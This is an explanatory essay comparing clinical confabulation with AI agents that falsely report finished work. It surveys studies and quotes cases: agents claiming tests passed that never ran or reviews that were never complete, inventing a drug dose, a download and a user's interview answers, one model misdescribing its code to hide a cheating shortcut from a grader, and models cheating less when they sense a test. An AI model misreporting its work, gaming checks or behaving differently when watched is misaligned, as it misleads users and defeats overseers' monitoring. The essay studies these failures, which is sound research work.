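# Clinical confabulation and AI models that falsely report success

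## What confabulation is, and what a false report of success is

Confabulation is a false memory or account that a person gives without intending to deceive, classically after brain damage. Physicians have described it since the late 1880s, mostly in patients with severe memory loss. Something that looks similar has since appeared in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps by running commands, opening files or changing database records. An agent usually ends with a message telling the user what it did, but sometimes the message describes work the agent never did or a result that does not exist. Clinicians have several rival explanations of why patients confabulate, and we can ask whether each one also fits the agents.

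*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient, C, who was 61 when a neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement. He admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. When he had been in a London hospital for about ten weeks, an interviewer asked how long he had been there, and C said, "I have been here two days." He also told the staff that he had just come back from abroad, and that he and his brother had not met for years because his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting him every week.

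Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program and make sure the tests still pass. The agent edits a file and runs the command to start the test suite, a collection of small automatic checks on the program. The command fails because a software package is missing from the machine, so no tests run. In its closing message, the agent writes, "I've fixed the bug and all tests pass."

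Neither a confabulation nor a false report of success sounds wrong, so a listener needs outside information to find the error. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) describe a patient who, while waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a sick friend. There was no sick friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

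### Definitions of confabulation

Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, complained that psychiatry was full of widely used but poorly defined terms, and that "confabulation" had not received the scrutiny that "delusion" had. Berlyne defined it as a "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness" that accompanies an "organically derived" amnesia (quoted in Schnider's 2003 review of the field). "Clear consciousness" excludes people who are delirious or half awake, and "organically derived" means that physical damage or disease of the brain caused the memory loss.

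Later authors have questioned nearly every part of that wording. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, counts drawings and actions as well as statements, and mentions a patient who mistook the hospital for his workplace and treated the nurses as office help. Dalla Barba and La Corte also describe confabulation as statements or actions "unintentionally incongruous" with the patient's history and present and future situation. Their wording omits amnesia and includes false accounts of what the patient will do tomorrow. There is some reason to drop amnesia from the definition, since Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* notes that clinicians have seen confabulation in people with no memory deficit.

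Researchers disagree even about whether a confabulation must be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity does not belong in the definition, because the same faulty process might produce a true statement one day and a false one the next. On this view, a confabulation is a claim made without proper grounds, which is why it is usually false. Nearly all modern definitions require that the person not intend to deceive, and Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying". Clinicians also distinguish confabulations prompted by a question from those that arise spontaneously.

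Philosophers and psychologists also use "confabulation" more broadly, for the explanations that people invent for their own attitudes and choices. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) starts from a well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson. In a supposed consumer survey, they asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly tended to pick the pair furthest to their right. When asked why, they mentioned features such as softness or colour, but not position. Bortolotti thinks they could not discover the real causes of their choice by introspection, so they gave the sort of reason that would make sense for choosing stockings.

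That experiment involves no brain damage or false memories. The participants know which pair they took and are wrong only about why they took it. To show where confabulation ends, Bortolotti imagines a participant who picks the right-hand pair because it really does look brightest to her, and who says so. She has a false belief about the stockings, but she isn't confabulating, because she accurately explains her choice.

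Language models make a version of this broader error. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The models often made choices that worked but gave the wrong reason why they worked. A false report of success is a mistake about what happened, so the narrow, clinical sense of confabulation is the better comparison.

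### Amnesia, the frontal lobes and the main conditions

Amnesia is a loss of memory far out of proportion to any loss of other mental abilities. In anterograde amnesia the patient cannot retain new information, and in retrograde amnesia the patient has lost memories of events from before the illness. Many patients have both. According to MedLink, a clinical reference work, people with the amnesia of Korsakoff's syndrome can repeat information straight back to the examiner but lose it as soon as something distracts them, and their retrograde amnesia commonly reaches back 25 years or more.

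One of Kopelman's patients, F, was a 47-year-old receptionist whose IQ of 115 matched her doctors' estimate of what it had been before she fell ill, but whose memory score was below 50. She confabulated profusely on admission and stopped within a month, but she still had amnesia when Kopelman's team tested her after three months without alcohol. Her case shows that a patient can have severe memory loss without confabulating, which is evidence against the view that confabulation simply follows from memory loss.

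F and C both had Korsakoff's syndrome, the condition in which physicians first described confabulation. It results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in people who have drunk heavily for years, but sometimes after prolonged vomiting or malnutrition. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff based his account on at least 46 patients, about a third of whom were not alcoholics. Pearce's *Wernicke-Korsakoff encephalopathy* reprints a translation in which Korsakoff describes people who seem normal until a long conversation reveals that they do not know whether they have eaten or got out of bed. If a visitor leaves such a patient and returns a few minutes later, the patient has no idea anyone had been there. Some of Korsakoff's patients made events up entirely, but according to MedLink's summary, they more often placed real events from their lives at the wrong time.

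Another common cause is a ruptured aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel, on the anterior communicating artery. This short vessel connects the main arteries at the front of the brain on the left and right sides and supplies part of the underside of the frontal lobes. Moscovitch's patient HW, a 61-year-old man, had widespread frontal damage after surgeons clipped a bleeding vessel there. He told Moscovitch that he had been married for about four months, but his records showed that he had been married for more than thirty years. When Moscovitch asked how he came to have four children, the eldest aged 32, HW laughed and said that they were adopted.

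The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets, matters most in these cases. A blow to the head can also destroy it. Schnider describes a tax accountant with extensive damage of this kind who walked out of the hospital, convinced that a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. In Schnider's theory, the orbitofrontal cortex normally suppresses memories irrelevant to the present, so a patient with damage there can mistake an old routine for something he has to do today.

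The anatomy of confabulation is more varied than these cases suggest. Confabulation also occurs in Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and several other conditions, and Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than twenty damaged brain areas in the published cases. The brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories of events, and they point out that patients who have lost it on both sides are profoundly amnesic but do not confabulate. It seems that some of the memory system must still work for a person to produce a false memory.

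### How an agent works, and what its transcript records

A language model writes text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text already present, called the context. At the start of a task, the context holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model cannot run a program or open a file itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives details such as the command to run. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context before the model writes its next step. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model writes its final report, the message in which it tells the user what it did.

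The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The user can often consult it but may read only the final report. In the invented coding agent example, the transcript would contain the command that should have started the tests, followed by an error message about the missing package.

Unlike C, who could not look up the ten weeks he had spent in hospital, an agent normally still has the error message in its context when it writes that all tests pass. But a context has a maximum size, and on very long tasks the surrounding software may cut or condense the older parts, so the transcript may contain text the model can no longer see. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) guarded against one form of this problem by giving agents files to review that would all fit into the context of every model they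 tested.

Training also affects whether a model falsely reports success. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its internal numbers to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a person, another model or an automatic check. If the scorer cannot distinguish a finished job from one that only looks finished, training rewards both equally. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

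### False success and overclaim

A false report of success is any final report that claims work or results that did not occur. Researchers have measured it in two ways, each comparing the report with different evidence.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as an agent's claim of completion that is contradicted by the actual state of the environment, meaning whatever the agent was supposed to change. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that the reservation is updated and that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card, but the airline's database contains no such refund. The claim need not be a sentence. In one of the two benchmarks that Advani analysed, the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, and an automatic test then checks whether the task was complete.

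Smyth and colleagues compare an agent's report with the transcript of its work. They define an overclaim as a claim of work that the transcript contradicts, for example that the agent read a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on how well the work turned out. An agent that skips half the files has not overclaimed if it admits this or leaves it out of the report, although Smyth and colleagues do class the omission as misleading.

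The coding agent's report could be an overclaim without being a false success, or the reverse. Suppose its repair was correct, and the programmer later installs the missing package, runs the suite and sees every test pass. The report is not a false success, because the program is in the state the agent reported, but it is an overclaim, because the agent had run no tests when it wrote that they passed. Now suppose the suite did run and every test passed, but because of a fault in the setup the tests checked an old copy of the program, and the new copy is broken. The report is not an overclaim, because it agrees with everything in the agent's transcript, but it is a false success. If the tests never ran and the repair was also wrong, the report is both.

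The dispute over whether confabulations must be false has a close parallel in agents' reports of success. An agent that passes on a misleading test result is wrong, but it accurately reports the evidence it had, like Bortolotti's participant who really did see the right-hand stockings as brighter. An agent that reports tests it never ran has no grounds for claiming success, even if the task did succeed. Overclaims are therefore closer to confabulation than false successes are. Many false successes will also be overclaims, but counting false successes alone mixes unsupported claims with honest reports of bad information.

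### How "confabulation" came into AI

"Confabulation" has an older technical use in neural network research, where it means a stable pattern of activity that corresponds to nothing the network has learned. Its current use owes more to dissatisfaction with "hallucination", the usual name for a language model's fluent but false statements. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give several reasons for this preference. A hallucination is a false perception, so the word suggests that a language model has sensory experiences. It can also be insensitive to people who live with mental illness, while "confabulation" is more neutral and signals that the error involves no malice. Healthy people also confabulate mildly whenever they reconstruct a half-forgotten event. Sui and colleagues concede that both words are psychiatric analogies that liken software to a person, and that many technical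 papers use them interchangeably.

Sui and colleagues also argue that false replies from chatbots are more story-like than true ones and in this respect resemble human confabulation. They trained a classifier to score how much a text reads like a narrative. In a set of dialogues whose replies people had written, the false replies averaged 0.62 and the true ones 0.52. In another set, whose false replies came from ChatGPT, the averages were 0.66 and 0.64. This second comparison matters more to an argument about chatbots, and its difference is small.

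The borrowed definition also came with a theory of why patients confabulate. For the clinical meaning, Sui and colleagues quote StatPearls, an online medical reference, which defines confabulation as generating a false memory without intending to deceive and adds the hypothesis that patients do this to fill gaps in their memories. One AI definition in the same survey equates confabulation with gap-filling, saying that the model seemingly fills gaps in its information with plausible words. Among clinicians, gap-filling is only one explanation of confabulation, and it is contested.

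When AI researchers took up the word "confabulation", the systems they studied mostly answered questions. A chatbot without tools takes no actions that it could misreport, so its errors concerned dates, people, court cases or the contents of a document, and researchers judged them against a source text or general knowledge. Researchers have kept this habit even though some systems now take actions too. Confabulating patients sometimes get history or geography wrong, but Moscovitch observes that their accounts are typically about themselves. An agent's claim that it ran the tests is also about its own recent past, so it resembles C's story about his brother more than a chatbot's wrong date for a battle.

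## How often agents report work they did not do

How often agents falsely report success depends on which runs we count. Of the 9,876 customer-service runs that Advani analysed, 616, or about 6%, ended in a false success. But Advani's definition only counts a success claim as false if the agent failed its task, which happened in 1,730 runs. Among those, the rate was 36%. A company estimating how many customers its agent will mislead needs the 6% figure, but the 36% figure is more useful for a comparison with patients because it measures how often agents claim success after failing.

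### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to test whether agents accurately report how much of a job they did. Three of the tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent checks a collection of mathematical proofs and turns a software team's backlog into a plan for the team's next stretch of work. Each task has between 100 and 519 files to review. Reviewing them all is tedious but feasible, since nothing is broken or missing. The agent is also asked to report how it scoped its review, so if it looked at only some of the files, it has an obvious place to say so.

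Eight of the twelve models were proprietary, and each ran in its developer's command-line program, as it would for a paying customer. The other four, which have downloadable weights, ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues counted an agent as having looked at a file if a tool result in the transcript contained at least one line of text found only in that file. A single line returned by a keyword search was enough, but the file's name alone was not. This rule is generous to the agents. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent looked at every file by this measure, it had read less than half of the lines.

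Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A separate model then compared each report with the list of untouched files. Of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent admitted the gap in 152, omitted it in 213 (27.5%), and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%). The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs. Explicit false claims of a complete review occurred in 35.9% of all runs.

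The table gives the results of Smyth and colleagues as percentages of each model's runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Explicitly overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
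| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Opus 5 misled their users in different ways. Grok usually didn't mention the files it had skipped, and rarely claimed to have read them. Opus 5 always mentioned whether it had read all the files, but sometimes falsely claimed that it had. Omissions and false claims might mislead a user equally, but only the false claims resemble confabulation, because an omission asserts nothing false.

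Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had seen under 10% of the text were roughly as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it. Overclaims are therefore not mostly a matter of rounding up, as when an agent reads 98 files out of 100 and writes "all".

Some agents delegate part of a job to subagents, which are other agents that they start and instruct. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because many more reviews were complete. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise does not necessarily mean that delegating makes agents less honest, because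 the two percentages describe different sets of reviews.

Omissions also accounted for the entire rise among incomplete reviews, since the share with explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%. An agent that works from its subagents' summaries may not know which files they skipped. The experiment did not test this possibility, but the possibility weakens the comparison with an agent working alone, whose context shows everything it opened.

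Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no action or a backup job that reports success when it has failed. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Those that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was partial. Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant text. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to find it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

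Some missed defects were in text the model had read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked whether to approve it. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct, standard form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step was justified, although the flawed step was the only one without a justification. The model seems to have described the proof it expected rather than the one it was given. Smyth and colleagues suspect that it recognised a familiar argument and never checked this version.

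OverclaimBench shows that an agent's report contradicts its transcript, but it can't show why. A transcript can establish that the agent never opened a file, but not whether the model registered this when it wrote that it had read everything, or whether anything in the model distinguished files it had read from files it had only seen listed. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. The 67.9% figure is also not a rate for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large and intricate partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming.

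### Failed tasks that agents call successful

The customer-service runs at the start of this section come from tau2-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who wants something such as a refund or a changed flight. A program checks the company's database at the end of each run. Advani took the runs that failed this check and searched the agent's closing message for phrases that assert a completed action ("has been refunded") or admit a failure ("I cannot"). This produced 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The remaining 361 runs matched both patterns or neither. In a sample of 200 messages, human readers agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

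False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also has some control over the system and can check whether a repair has worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can catch them. Or a customer who replies that the phone still has no signal may give the agent evidence it would otherwise lack, which would make it better informed but no more honest. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 3% amounts to 15 runs from a single domain, which differs from the other two in other ways as well, and Advani treats the role of checking as a hypothesis.

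The share of failures that models falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that the model did not check the database. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked, then told the customer that it had.

In AppWorld, the second benchmark, agents use simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. They report success or failure in a database field, so it is clear what counts as a claim. Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent filled in this field, it reported success in 1,425, or 75.8%. Advani excluded from this count two of the four agent designs, because they record "success" whenever they finish, and 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations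 old.

Many of the false successes on AppWorld came from agents that looked things up, changed nothing and then declared the task done. They were a larger share of failures on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. It is impossible to tell from a list of calls whether the agents stopped before finding out that there was more to do, or knew and claimed success anyway.

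### Why model judges miss false successes

Companies often monitor agents by having a second model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the task was completed. Advani compared judges with much simpler classifiers using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector that scores how likely each run is to be a false success, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, one that guesses has 0.5, and one below 0.5 tends to give real successes the higher score.

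Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on tau2-bench, and the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own task specification, so a lack of information about the task does not explain the poor results. The judges relied heavily on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs containing phrases of completion 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than runs containing phrases of failure, regardless of what had happened in the database.

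The classifiers use only counts of words and word pairs, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to occur in false successes. On tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training examples, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. If a company had people review 10% of its runs, the runs selected by a classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for those selected by the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

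The gap was even wider on AppWorld, where a classifier that saw only the sequence of calls scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. But the AppWorld set contained false successes and honestly reported failures but no real successes, so the 0.95 does not measure how well the classifier would pick out false successes in ordinary work. The tau2-bench classifiers depend heavily on vocabulary specific to the domain they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70.

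Model judges may still be able to do this job. Advani's were GPT-4o, o3-mini and others of similar age, and newer models may check a transcript more carefully. The classifiers' success shows that runs ending in a false success tend to contain different words from runs ending in a real one. That difference could exist whether the agent was mistaken or lying, so we learn little from it about the agents' inner workings.

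### Tasks that cannot be done as asked

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks that were impossible to complete, unlike the OverclaimBench reviews, which an agent could in principle have completed. In some tasks, the tool for reading files was broken. In others, the file opened but did not contain the information the task called for, or the right file was unreadable and a similarly named one was in the same folder. The remaining tasks asked the agent to download a document when it had no download tool or when the document did not exist, and then to do further work with it. The percentages below are shares of all runs, but because no run could succeed, they are best compared with the shares of failed runs in other studies.

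On average across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, agents did not report the problem in 62.5% of runs with a broken reading tool and 76.4% of runs with an irrelevant file. In 53.6% of runs with a similarly named file, they used that file's contents without mentioning the switch. When the document did not exist, agents failed to report this in 60.7% of runs, and in 45% they wrote a document, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. Reports counted as honest if they hinted in any way that the file was synthetic.

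One agent had to find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, in a file. Its own log contained "Dose found: None", so it had received the information that there was no dose, but it still gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues call such behaviour deception, but their definition requires only that the report make the work look more successful than it was, whatever the agent intended.

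Guo and colleagues also changed parts of the users' instructions to see what made agents hide a failure. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report that a file would not open. When the researchers removed this requirement from the tasks with a broken tool or an irrelevant file, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus hid the failure in 47.5% of runs instead of 87.5%, and two other models also improved considerably. Explicitly telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem reduced the rates too, but the three models still hid between 25% and 50% of failures.

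Before presenting the work at a conference in 2026, Guo and colleagues also gave an agent a tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% of runs to 25% when the agent's reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when its download tool was missing. The demand for a neatly formatted answer seems to cause some of the false reports in this benchmark, but many seem to have another cause.

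### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks don't measure how often this happens to people at work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. They used a model to extract every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and 16,118 episodes remained after a second check removed poorly supported cases. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for example by saying that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.

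That percentage is a share of the episodes that developers objected to. It corresponds to roughly 3,600 episodes, which occurred in at most about 18% of sessions. But Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat. The data therefore miss the false reports that developers believed, which do the most harm.

Tang and colleagues found that developers corrected their agents less often between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those corrections. Because corrections became less frequent overall, false reports did not necessarily increase. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either group. Part of the overall trend may reflect growth in the number of command-line sessions, where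 inaccurate self-reports are more common.

The conversation did not show a cause for 48% of the inaccurate self-reports. Some of these are probably honest errors. For example, an agent may code a button that should work, report that it works, and then learn from the developer that it doesn't.

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read whole sessions instead of relying on complaints. The model flagged what Transluce called overselling, where the user would come away with a better impression of the work than the transcript supports. It flagged 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the staff sessions.

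Most of the cases in the 34.7% were mild. In one borderline case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about the design of a program, but the interview tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved a summary of these decisions for other agents to follow. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up.

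The agent's account was detailed, plausible and wrong, but the transcript does not show whether the model mistook the invented choices for the user's or knew they were its own. Transluce counts any claim without a basis as fabrication, whatever the agent may have believed.

The sixfold difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's staff shows how much the rate can depend on who uses the agent and for what. The two groups differ in too many ways to identify the cause, and Transluce warns against comparing models for the same reason. A second model sceptically checked only the severe verdicts, so we can be more confident in the 1.8% than in the 34.7%. Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of their sessions from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent.

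### The newest models

Developers themselves have begun to measure false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each new model. They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6% of that model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

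Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 39% of its runs on OverclaimBench. Anthropic's test and OverclaimBench set different tasks and define a false report differently, so both numbers can be right. But a developer can't assume that a model with a low rate on one kind of report will be reliable on another.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an early test, which peralice calls very tentative, of a newer Anthropic model on a benchmark of tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. When it cheated, it described its code as using slightly different numbers from the ones the code contained, and the difference was enough to hide the shortcut. These descriptions looked innocent, so the automatic grader at first appeared to have flagged the runs by mistake.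 peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but a model can cheat less without describing its work any more accurately.

A further difficulty is that the newest models often recognise when they are being tested. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model's cheating on one task fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, researchers examining the model's internals found signs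 that it believed it was being tested and that this affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

If models report their work more honestly when they suspect a test, benchmarks will understate how often they make false reports to real users. Sessions from ordinary work largely avoid this problem, but they quickly become outdated. The newest model in Transluce's breakdown of the SWE-chat sessions is Claude Opus 4.7, which accounts for 46 sessions.

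## Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians have suspected for more than a century that false memories given in answer to a question have a different cause from those that patients produce unasked. If they are right, an explanation that fits one kind may not fit the other, so it matters which kind an AI agent's false report resembles. Agents write final reports because their tasks call for them.

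In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described "confabulation of embarrassment", also called momentary confabulation, in which a patient seems to cover a memory lapse by making something up. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on drug use and memory, he contrasted it with a spontaneous form full of dream-like ideas. In 1972 Berlyne drew a similar distinction between "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation. He thought momentary confabulations always followed a question and consisted of real memories moved to the wrong time. In 1987 Kopelman replaced these terms with "provoked" and "spontaneous", which most researchers now use.

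The term "provoked" describes only the circumstances, unlike "embarrassment," which was a guess about the patient's motive. But Kopelman also proposed that the two types differ in origin. According to *Confabulations and related disorders* (Dalla Barba and Kopelman, 2017), he considered provoked confabulation part of normal thinking and spontaneous confabulation a product of brain disease. Schnider provides some support for the first claim, noting that healthy people also confabulate when pressed for details of a holiday they remember poorly. Psychiatric Times suggests this may happen because we partly reconstruct our memories, and the reconstruction goes wrong when little of the original remains.

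By the 1990s many authors were using "spontaneous" for any confabulation that was elaborate, grandiose or frequent. This made it hard to find out whether spontaneous confabulation was a separate disorder or just a severe form of the provoked kind, because severity had become part of the definition.

### Sixteen amnesic patients

Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tried to measure the two kinds of confabulation without assuming that either was worse. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia in a rehabilitation unit in Bern. The amnesia had various causes, including burst aneurysms, head injuries, strokes and Korsakoff's syndrome. All the patients could repeat at least five digits, but none could recall more than four words from a 16-word list after a delay. Since every patient's recall was this poor, a difference between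 those who confabulated and those who did not was unlikely to reflect worse amnesia.

An examiner can never be certain that a patient's story was unprompted, because even the presence of a supervisor might trigger it. Schnider and colleagues therefore used a criterion suggested by Berlyne and classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on a confabulation. A patient who said he was going to give a speech to parliament would qualify only if he also acted on the belief, for example by packing a suitcase for the trip. Six of the 16 patients met this criterion.

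To measure provoked confabulation, the researchers counted intrusions, which are words that a person wrongly recalls as being on the list. A hundred healthy people had averaged one intrusion each over the whole test. Eleven of the patients were above the normal range.

Patient 1, a 58-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm, made no intrusions. She was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list of words. But she would walk into another patient's room and say it was her living room. She left one test session to watch her children, who she said were playing on the terrace, although they were all adults. Another time, she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that her little boy had not been fed.

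Patient 16, a 42-year-old woman who had been in a road accident, made 37 intrusions. Most were items from other tests, some of which she had taken days earlier. She knew where she was, soon managed her daily life alone, and never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief.

Together the two women show a double dissociation, in which each of two problems occurs without the other. Patient 16 alone would not have shown that the problems are separate, since she might have had a mild form of the same disorder. But if spontaneous confabulation were the severe form, Patient 1 should have made many intrusions. As a group, the six spontaneous confabulators made no more intrusions than the other ten patients. The two problems can also occur together, as in Patient 2, who made 26 intrusions and once went to a doctor's office to ask for the telephone so that he could arrange that afternoon's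 deer hunt.

### Fake questions and repeated pictures

Schnider and colleagues then tested three possible causes. One was the old idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memories. To be sure there was a gap, they asked about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" They mixed 15 fake questions with 15 about real people, places and words. Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. These differences were not statistically significant, and patients who made more intrusions did not answer significantly more fake questions.

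The mean of 3.2 still looks high, but only five of the spontaneous confabulators took this test. The published mean, median and range imply that two of them gave 15 of the group's 16 answers and two others gave none. A general readiness to invent answers therefore can't explain every case of spontaneous confabulation. With so few patients, though, the experiment could easily have missed a tendency that only some of them have.

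Another possibility was that confabulating patients fail to store new experiences, and so have nothing true to report. Recall is a poor test of storage, because a person may have stored a word but be unable to recall it, so the researchers tested recognition instead. Patients saw 120 pictures, one after another, and said whether each had already appeared. Eight of the pictures came back five times each, after an average of 20 others, too many to hold in short-term memory. The patients took versions of the test with drawings of objects, meaningless designs and made-up words.

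The spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other amnesic patients on all three versions. Several patients, including some spontaneous confabulators, scored in the normal range. Recognition scores had no significant correlation with intrusions either. At least some of the patients who confabulated must have been storing new information normally.

The third experiment tested whether patients could tell when they had formed a memory. An hour after seeing the drawings of objects, they saw the same drawings again, but a different eight were repeated. The researchers told them to forget the earlier run and say only whether a drawing had already appeared in the current one. Every drawing was familiar, so patients had to tell whether they had seen it in the last few minutes or only an hour earlier.

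The score for this experiment was

(FP₂ / hits₂) − (FP₁ / hits₁)

where the small numbers stand for the two runs. Hits are repeated drawings that the patient correctly recognised, with a maximum of 40. FP stands for false positives, which are drawings that the patient wrongly said had already appeared in that run.

Suppose a patient has 30 hits in each run, with 3 false positives in the first and 18 in the second. The score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. A second patient, with a weaker memory, has only 20 hits in each run, with 6 false positives in the first and 8 in the second, for a score of 8/20 − 6/20, or 0.1. The second patient did worse in the first run, but the first patient was much more confused by memories of the drawings from an hour earlier.

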